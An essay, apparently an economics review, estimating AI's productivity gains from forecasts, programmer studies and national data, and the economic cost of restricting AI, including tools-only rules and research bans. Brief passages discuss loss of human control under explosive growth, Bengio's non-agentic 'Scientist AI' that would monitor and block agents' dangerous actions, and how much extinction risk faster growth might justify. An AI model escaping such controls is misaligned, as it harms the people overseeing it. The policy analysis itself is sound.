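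The third row depends on which early trials are counted. Acemoglu averaged a trial of office writing and a study of customer-service agents. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment that found a 56 percent gain for programmers. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was too narrowly defined. Later data on programmers support his caution.

Both calculations predate the wide use of coding agents. They also cover only the production of goods and services, the part of the dividend that Sytsma's Tool World omits. Aghion and Bunel expect the extra growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, leaving TFP about 7 percent higher than it would be without AI.

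For comparison, annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the US computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Electricity took about thirty years to have this effect. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with every machine lined up along one turning shaft, and output rose only after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

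### Newer forecasts

Forecasts since then have mostly been closer to Aghion and Bunel's. An OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains for 65 US industries and arrived at up to 0.9 points. The largest gains were in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in manual work, so a country's gain depends partly on its mix of industries. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gave 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth for countries such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan.

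Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* uses 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users instead of the early trials. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed for each task without AI, and how long the user took with AI. The average time saving was about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted the savings by how much time and pay go to each task, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt current AI within ten years. Under these assumptions, annual growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points for labour productivity and 1.1 points for total factor productivity (TFP).

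This is probably too high, even for the AI of the time. Claude has no record of the time people spend checking or correcting its work after a conversation ends. Its time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, the rank correlation between its estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts.

Anthropic's method of adding up the savings also raises the total. It uses logarithms, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If AI cut the time for every affected task by 80 percent, a gain of 1.8 points a year would mean that it helped with about 11 percent of all work. Those savings would free about 9 percent of all working hours. If the economy needed tasks in fixed proportions, that would raise output by nearly 10 percent over the decade, or 0.9 points a year. So about half of the original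 figure depends on people wanting much more of whatever AI makes cheaper.

In January 2026, Anthropic revised its estimate of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth to account for tasks at which Claude fails. Claude speeds up work that requires a college degree 12-fold and work that requires only a high school education 9-fold, but it succeeds slightly less often at the college-level work. Multiplying each time saving by the success rate lowered the estimate to 1.2 percentage points for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for businesses that build Claude into their own software. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real world*, the estimate falls further once Anthropic allows for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up. Even 1 point a year would be a large gain from existing tools, since US productivity growth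 has averaged about 2 percent since 1947.

### Programmers before and after AI

Software is the best place to test these forecasts, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Results from randomised trials vary widely. In several, programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks and took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They believed it had made them 20 percent faster, as Dubach recounts on his blog. The trial is a poor guide to current AI because it was small and used the tools of early 2025. But the gap between the developers' estimate and their measured speed is still a reason to discount surveys, including the one in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

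Newer evidence covers better tools but without random assignment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a batch of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging adds it to the product.)

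The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels increased output 1.46-fold.

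The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Averaged over the whole period, the same comparison gives about 22 percent. Two stricter methods give 14 and 18 percent, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. These methods may understate the effect, because they count any improvement that reached everyone at once, such as a better AI model, as general change over time and not as an effect of AI.

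The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features per developer also roughly doubled, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on engineers' use of it, and He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Even there, the gain was 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 and only 12 percent in older ones, which is not clearly different from zero. Many banks and government offices run on old code, so their gains may be smaller.

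### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI remains at each stage of making software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted AI, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete assignments on their own. In the table, a commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

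| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside | Agents alone | All three (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 |

A 17-fold increase in code is associated with 30 percent more releases. This comparison slightly understates AI's effect, since agents that work alone cannot publish releases and so contribute nothing to the 30 percent. Developers may adopt AI just when they are starting a busy project, so Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23 percent more commits in the long run, compared with 109 percent more with agents that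 work alongside people.

This is also one of the few datasets that separate tools from autonomous AI. About four fifths of the extra commits came from autocomplete and from agents that a developer works with directly, and the rest came from agents that work alone. The extra pull requests were split about evenly between the two groups. Agents that work alone are newer and may catch up.

Releases rise less than code output because programmers spend only part of their time writing code. Anthropic's forecast uses Claude's estimate that they spend 23 percent of it writing and maintaining code, and the rest on rewriting programs, testing, documentation, meetings and other work. If AI made writing and maintaining code instantaneous and nothing else changed, programmers would finish 30 percent more work. This is close to the release figure partly by luck, because the 23 percent is an AI's guess and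 newer agents also help with other stages.

Demirer and colleagues calculate that an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows fits the pattern best. This is even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues fitted their estimate to autocomplete alone. When they used it to predict the effect of agents that work alongside the developer, the predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low. For agents that work alone, the prediction was about right for commits but far too low for pull requests. This suggests that the agents were doing some of the later work themselves, such as preparing pull requests. An elasticity measured while people do the later stages therefore can't show what would happen if AI took them over too.

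Code review has come under the most strain of any stage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The company responded by giving much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. A larger survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. The change also makes it harder to separate tools from autonomous AI, because a company that began with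 assistants for its programmers ended up merging almost a third of their work without a human check.

Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply on two of the four platforms, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger because a company already knows what it needs.

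The average gain across all programmers is much smaller than the gain among enthusiastic users. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States and has raised quarterly code output by 3.6 percent. The gains went to experienced programmers, and beginners showed no significant benefit. A study by He and colleagues, by contrast, found similar gains for junior and senior engineers. Unlimited access to AI tools and a company-wide push to use them may have helped the junior engineers, but neither study tested this.

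### The national statistics

If these gains were already large across the economy, they should show up in national productivity. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US labour productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its ten-year average. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he credits AI, and notes that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, Imas (2026) at first found no effect in the national data, but changed his view in March after the government revised the figures upwards.

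Other explanations are at least as plausible. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that output has been growing about as fast as it did before the pandemic, while growth in labour input has slowed by 1.3 percentage points a year. AI could have caused that slowdown by replacing workers, but firms could also have let go of staff they had kept on through a downturn, which would raise output per hour without any new technology. The pickup is also narrow. The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* finds that a small group of industries accounts for most of it, and that industries making up well over half of the economy together contributed nothing.

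If AI caused the acceleration in productivity, the sectors that use it most should have accelerated most. Syverson (2026) finds only a weak link between the two. The link more than doubles when he leaves out retail, where productivity sped up a lot with little AI use, but he warns against reading much into a result that depends on dropping one sector. His comparison also starts in 2019, several years before most firms had any generative AI to use.

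### Specialised AI in science

Evidence on AI in research is thinner, and most of it counts papers or topics instead of useful inventions. The best-known system is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of proteins. A protein's shape helps biologists work out what it does and which drugs might act on it, and finding it in a laboratory can take months or years. Hill and Stein (2026) compared proteins whose shape was unknown before AlphaFold2 with proteins whose shape was already known. Basic research on the first group increased relative to the second, according to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026). So a tool built for one task changed what biologists study. The comparison doesn't show whether AlphaFold2 has led to more new drugs, and it can't rule out that some of the new work came at the expense of research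 on other proteins.

Hao and others (2026) studied scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63 percent. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect on a scientist's output. At the software company, He and colleagues declined to compare early adopters directly with their colleagues because the early adopters were already far more productive before they used AI.

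The narrowing of topics could matter more for growth than the number of papers. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it may draw scientists towards well-studied questions, and people with the same tools may pursue the same ideas. This would lower $\lambda$, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work in the idea production function. AlphaFold2 had the opposite effect because it supplied data where they were missing, so the effect on the direction of research seems to vary by tool.

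Laboratory research has bottlenecks too. GNoME, another DeepMind system, proposed a huge number of new materials, but as Aghion and Bunel note, somebody still has to make and test them. In drug research, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to discard its false leads. Anthropic's usage data show that Claude can help with half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not with the hands-on laboratory work that takes up most of the day.

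Economists and journalists widely cited a 2024 study that reported large gains from AI in a materials laboratory, but MIT, where its author was a student, has since disavowed it. No comparably detailed study has replaced it, so there is no reliable measurement of how much AI raises the output of a whole industrial laboratory.

### What better research tools add to growth

Several economists, including Besiroglu and others (2024), describe AI as an invention in the method of inventing, because it could make all later research more productive. Estimates of how much this adds to growth still rely heavily on assumptions. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation* summarises work by Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London, who extrapolates from recent investment in software, data and software research. His central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point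 a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. This estimate combines the effects of using AI in research and elsewhere, so it does not show how much each contributes.

Aghion and Bunel's inputs allow a rough comparison of AI's gains in research and in production. If AI saves 40 percent of the labour on 30 percent of tasks in both, it frees 12 percent of researchers' time, enough for about 14 percent more research. Technology would eventually be 4 percent higher than without AI if returns to research are one third, or 1.5 percent higher with the elasticity of 0.12 that Erdil and Barnett use. The same savings in production raise TFP by 6.8 percent, and they arrive sooner. For research to match that gain, the tools would have to raise research output by 22 percent with returns of one third, or 73 percent with returns of 0.12. A few tools like AlphaFold2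 may do that within their own fields, but the evidence doesn't come close to showing it for research as a whole.

Firms may also use better tools to make smaller discoveries. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which favours radical inventions. It also helps rivals, which shortens the time each invention stays profitable. Under some conditions, firms first respond to automation with more ambitious projects, then shift to small, quick improvements as AI takes over more of the work. Progress may still speed up because inventions come more often, or it may slow if each becomes too minor. The model shows this could happen, but its simulation uses chosen values and doesn't establish how likely it is.

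These figures all assume a one-time improvement in tools, but tools keep improving. If each decade brought another 14 percent increase in research output, technology would grow about 0.4 points a year faster for as long as that continued, again assuming returns of one third. Repeating the savings in production every decade would add nearly 0.7 points. Gains have already come in succession in software, where the increase in releases went from 10 percent with autocomplete to 30 percent with agents in about four years. The two studies of programmers disagree about the cause. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growing effect of agents mainly to better models, while He and colleagues find that gains rise the more a developer has used the tools, but cannot separate this from the release of new models. If practice is the main cause, gains would continue for a while even with today's AI. If better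 models are the cause, the next gain depends on AI that can do more of the work people still do between writing code and releasing a product people want.

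## What restricting some AI capabilities would cost

Restricting AI reduces output only by what AI would have added, so the loss depends on how much work AI could otherwise have taken over. A government could ban the automation of AI research, ban the automation of all research, reserve a fixed share of tasks for people, or allow AI only as a tool. If AI could do a tenth of all tasks, either research ban would lower output by half a percent or less after ten years, but would eventually lower annual growth by about three percentage points. The other two restrictions also limit AI in production, which could reduce output by a much larger percentage within a generation.

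### Banning automated AI research

Under the narrowest ban, only people work on improving AI software and chips, but AI may still be used in production and in research on drugs, crops or materials. That leaves only the terms for production (1) and general research (0.53) in Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth. AI would have to do about 65 percent of the tasks in each of these two sectors before growth exploded, compared with 13 percent of tasks in every sector without a ban. With the higher returns to general research that Ekerdt and Wu estimate, the threshold would be 50 percent.

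The table gives long-run growth below and above these thresholds. The rates come from the model's equations, assuming that the population grows by 1 percent a year and that people improve chips and software by a combined 6 percent a year. Without AI, this economy grows by 1.5 percent a year.

| Share of permitted tasks that AI does | No restriction | No automated AI research | No automated research at all |
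|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 25% | explodes | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | explodes | 23% | 8% |
| 70% | explodes | explodes | 17% |

In the first row, banning automated AI research lowers annual growth by 2.9 percentage points. Most of that loss depends on one uncertain estimate, the returns to chip research. If those returns are 2.5 instead of 5, annual growth is 2.8 percent without the ban and 2.3 percent with it.

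The loss would also build slowly. Suppose that AI takes over its tenth of the tasks without a sudden jump in efficiency, that capital keeps pace with output, and that doubling research effort at first doubles the speed of progress. After ten years without a ban, chips would be improving by 5.4 percent a year instead of 5, and output would be 0.2 percent higher than with the ban. By then AI would have raised output by about 8 percent, nearly all of it through its use in production.

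The ban would cost far more if it prevented a software explosion. In the simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, output becomes infinite within six years. With the ban, the same economy would grow by about 2 percent a year if human engineers progressed at the rates above. In a less extreme case, the ban prevents a thousandfold improvement in software while AI does a tenth of production tasks. Output would then be 6 percent lower than without the ban if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and a third lower if it is 1.

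If the elasticity is below 1 and AI's share of production tasks never changes, the ban causes almost no permanent loss of production. Human engineers eventually make computing so plentiful that the tasks left to people limit production anyway, and the ban only delays that point. The main loss is that AI may take over new tasks later. Sytsma's median value for getting self-replicating agents a year earlier is about 60 percent of a year's GDP, though about a third of that is growth that would have happened without agents. If each year of delay cost the same, a five-year delay would cost roughly three years' GDP, or two excluding that growth.

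A freeze on AI would go further than a ban on automating its development, because people would also stop improving chips and software. Under a freeze, an economy with a tenth of its permitted tasks automated would grow by 1.6 percent a year, hardly faster than with no AI.

### Banning all automated research

The second ban extends the first from AI research to all research, leaving AI only in production. If AI automates a tenth of tasks, this extension lowers growth by only 0.4 points more, because the returns to general research are low. If AI automates half of all tasks, the extension lowers growth by 15 points more. In that case, each round of feedback is 77 percent as large as the one before when general research is automated, compared with 50 percent when only production is. The rounds therefore add up to more than twice as much when general research is automated.

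After ten years, with a tenth of tasks automated, the wider ban would lower output by about 0.5 percent. If research has weak links, the ban's long-run effect would also be on the level of output, not its growth rate. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between research tasks, freeing scientists from a tenth of their tasks would raise research effort by 16 percent and eventually raise output by about 8 percent. The ban would prevent that gain.

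If Trammell and Korinek are right, fully automating production would transform the economy even under a ban on automated research. How much growth the ban would prevent also depends on what the law counts as automated research. A ban on AI that plans and runs its own experiments would still let biologists use protein-folding programs, so medicine would keep whatever benefits they bring.

### Reserving tasks for people

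A rule that people must do a fifth of all tasks does not reduce output until AI could do more than four fifths of them. After that, it lowers output permanently. By the free-task formula, output could at most double at an elasticity of 0.3, or rise fivefold at 0.5. If AI would do 99 percent of tasks without the rule, those limits would be about sevenfold and a hundredfold, so the rule would reduce potential output by 72 percent at the lower elasticity and 95 percent at the higher one.

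Those limits assume that workers and capital stay in their current tasks. In an economy that used only labour, if everyone whose work AI took over could do the reserved work equally well, the limit at an elasticity of 0.3 would be tenfold instead of twofold. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach a tenfold limit in about nine years and a twofold limit in less than three.

Better tools would raise the limit. Once machines make everything else plentiful, total output rises in proportion to what people produce in the reserved tasks, so a tool that makes people twice as productive at those tasks doubles output. The limit also depends on which tasks are reserved. Reserving live music and crafts for people might reduce output very little, if Restrepo is right that the economy can grow without more of them. Requiring a person to approve every payment and delivery would make almost every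 bottleneck depend on human labour.

### Allowing only tools

Sytsma's RAND simulation estimates the effect of the fourth restriction, under which AI may assist people but never work alone. Median growth, which a few extreme runs do not distort, is 4.6 percent a year with autonomous agents and 2.0 percent with tools only. At those rates, the tools-only economy is about 40 percent smaller by 2045. The same rates imply a loss of 22 percent after ten years, but that is probably too high, because in most runs the economy with agents takes 10 to 15 years to diverge from the tools-only one.

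The estimate for 2045 is probably too high as well, because Sytsma's tools contribute nothing to production. If such tools added 0.68 percentage points to annual growth for twenty years, the rate Aghion and Bunel estimate, the loss would shrink from 40 to 31 percent. A law might also allow narrow autonomous systems, such as driverless lorries. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automating a quarter of production tasks adds 2.2 points to annual growth, which on its own would reduce the loss by 2045 to about 7 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same automation would raise output only once, by about 18 percent, leaving a loss of just under 30 percent.

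| Restriction | Model and main assumption | Cost after ten years | Cost in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated AI research | Davidson and colleagues, AI does 10% of permitted tasks | 0.2% of output | 2.9 points of growth a year |
| No automated research | The same | 0.5% of output | 3.3 points of growth a year |
| People do a fifth of tasks | Free-task formula, elasticity 0.3, AI could do 99% | None until AI could do over 80% | 72% of output |
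| Tools only | Sytsma's median growth rates | At most 22% of output | About 40% of output by 2045 |

Except for the growth rates that Sytsma reports, these figures are calculated from the models, which differ too much for a close ranking. The first two rows assume an elasticity of 1, which makes the long-run cost of the research bans look high, and no software explosion, which makes the ten-year cost look low.

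### Proposals to keep most of the benefits

The best-known advocates of restraint would restrict AI less than Sytsma's tools-only economy does. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes to rule out AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would allow systems with one of these properties, and systems with two under tighter management. Developers could still build a program that bids in auctions on its own, a superhuman Go player, or a general system that answers questions but takes no action. They could also combine several limited systems into one that is both general and capable, as long as people could understand and control the whole.

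Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that medicine already has biologists and chemists, who would make enormous use of better tools, and that companies would respond to limits on computing by making smaller systems better and more specialised. He concedes that slower progress on cures would be "a real cost". He also expects AI to displace much labour even without artificial general intelligence (AGI). If so, the tools he describes would take over many production tasks, and the loss would be much smaller than in Sytsma's simulation. But he doesn't estimate the loss, and strict limits on computing could come close to the freeze that left growth at 1.6 percent.

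Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar case. In a 2024 talk in Lisbon, reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He would give up AI that is smarter than people and can do virtually any task, and keep tools that solve particular problems. His institute says such tools would offer the specific benefits of advanced AI without the catastrophic risks. AGI may be unnecessary for developing a better cancer drug, but the last tasks left to automate in the economy are too varied for anyone to build a tool for each.

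*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would keep generality but give up agency. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Developers would train it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the world, so changing the world wouldn't help it meet that objective. It would also keep no memory of earlier questions. A biologist could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between two theories of a disease, then run the experiment and give it the result.

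This restriction is the closest of the four to tools only, but it still allows AI research. Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for the system, one of which is helping people build smarter AI more safely. Another is checking the actions that AI agents propose and blocking dangerous ones, so some agents might still operate. They also acknowledge that feeding the system's answers and new observations back into the next question would turn it into an agent, so its safety depends partly on how its owners use it. The design is still a research plan, and nobody knows yet whether a system without goals or memory could match agents at science.

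### Whether tools can stand in for agents

People who think the growth depends on autonomy will doubt that these proposals would preserve most of it. Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools because a person who approves every step slows the work down, and Sytsma's results support the same conclusion once agents can do every job. The evidence so far is more favorable to tools. On GitHub, about four fifths of the extra commits that followed AI adoption came from autocomplete and from agents working alongside a developer, both of which a tools-only rule could allow. That share could fall quickly as agents improve.

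Bill Anderson-Samways, in an essay for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, argues that AI's economic benefits depend on its "degree of generality". His reason is the Baumol effect. If narrow AI makes everything else cheap, services that depend on human time, such as healthcare and education, take up a growing share of the economy and slow its growth. These services also need public money, so a government could see high growth and still struggle to pay for hospitals. He thinks only an AI that could do every task would remove the problem, but he considers such an AI far too dangerous to rush to build.

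He adds that strong narrow AI may be the shortest path to general AI, so a society that allows the first may be unable to prevent the second. A limit on generality would also restrict many tools that people already use. Chatbots and coding assistants run on general language models and account for most of the measured gains in office work and programming. AlphaFold2 would still be allowed because it does only one thing. A limit on autonomy would allow both kinds of tool, so at present it would sacrifice much less economic benefit than a limit on generality.

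Aguirre answers that a society can always wait and build AGI later, once it is safe. Sytsma's figures can be used to estimate the cost of waiting, though his own comparison exaggerates it. He values each month of delay at about 5 percent of a year's GDP. A very cautious planner would give up agents until 2045 in return for safety worth 1.2 years' GDP, so Sytsma reasons that a delay of about 24 months exceeds that threshold. But a two-year delay cannot cost the same planner as much as having no agents for twenty years. His calculation takes the monthly cost from the median run but the threshold from an unusually cautious planner.

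### How much risk extra consumption is worth

Output imperfectly measures what a restriction costs, because an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In Sytsma's summary of the argument, growth stays moderate and manageable if AI progress still needs human labour. If AI can multiply its own research effort, explosive growth and the loss of human control both become real possibilities. Even explosive growth may not justify extreme risks, depending on people's attitude to risk.

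That attitude depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A small calculation in the spirit of Jones's model shows how. Set today's consumption at 1, suppose that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, and give death a value of zero. With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

At today's consumption this is 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9. No amount of consumption can raise it past 7.

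Now compare a restricted economy that doubles consumption with an unrestricted one that multiplies it by ten but carries a one-time risk $\delta$ of killing everyone. The two are equally good when

$$(1-\delta) \times 6.9 = 6.5$$

which gives a $\delta$ of about 6 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The last column assumes that people have forty years left to live, and that unrestricted AI would add another ten.

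| Curvature of utility | Tenfold instead of double | Unlimited instead of double | Tenfold, plus ten more years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | any risk short of certainty | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 7% | 25% |
| 3 | 2% | 2% | 21% |

These are the highest risks worth taking if only people alive today count. Including future generations, who would never exist after an extinction, would lower these limits, possibly to almost zero. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. At a curvature of 2 or more, an economic singularity is worth barely more than a tenfold gain, so the difference between fast and explosive growth hardly affects the choice. A restricted economy that reaches twice today's consumption already provides most of the benefit that consumption can bring.

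People would lose much more from restricting AI if it could lengthen their lives than if it could only raise their consumption. Each additional year of life is worth about as much as the one before, even to someone who is already very rich. Jones likewise finds that people should accept more risk from AI if it would lengthen their lives.

### Medical progress

Medicine is the strongest reason to think that growth figures understate the value of research. GDP includes what people spend on a drug, but not the years of life they gain from it. On the assumptions above, an extra year of life for people with forty years left is worth as much as a 16 to 20 percent increase in their consumption for the rest of their lives. Aghion and Bunel's inputs implied a research gain of about 4 percent of output. If automated research added even one year to average life expectancy, banning it would reduce welfare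 by several times as much as it reduced measured output.

The size of the medical gain is very uncertain. A contributor to the online discussion *the costs of caution* suggests that AGI in 2035 could bring a cure for cancer forward from 2200 to 2040, allowing several years for trials and distribution. The loss from giving up AGI depends almost entirely on when a cure would arrive without it. If scientists with good tools would find one by 2060, the delay would be 20 years instead of 160, and nothing in the argument shows that they couldn't.

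Human trials could also limit the gain, because they are the kind of bottleneck that Benjamin Jones includes in his model of research. If a new drug takes twelve years to develop, six of them in human trials, it would still take six years even if AI made every other step instantaneous. The contributor replies that AI might find ways to verify a drug without human trials, and that patients could first buy it in countries that allowed its sale. Regulators would need a lot of evidence before they trusted such a method, and for now that evidence would have to come from trials.

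How much medical progress would be lost depends on which of the four restrictions is adopted. Under a ban on automated AI research, AI agents could still search for drugs, but they would improve more slowly. A ban on all automated research would end those searches, and a tools-only rule would keep a scientist in charge of every project.

Waiting also does more harm in medicine than in the rest of the economy, because people can still benefit from growth that comes ten years late, while a late cure can't help those who died before it arrived. Aguirre writes that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits if society waited until AGI was safe. In a rich country, roughly 1 percent of the population dies each year, so about a tenth of the people now alive, most of them old or already ill, would die during a ten-year wait.
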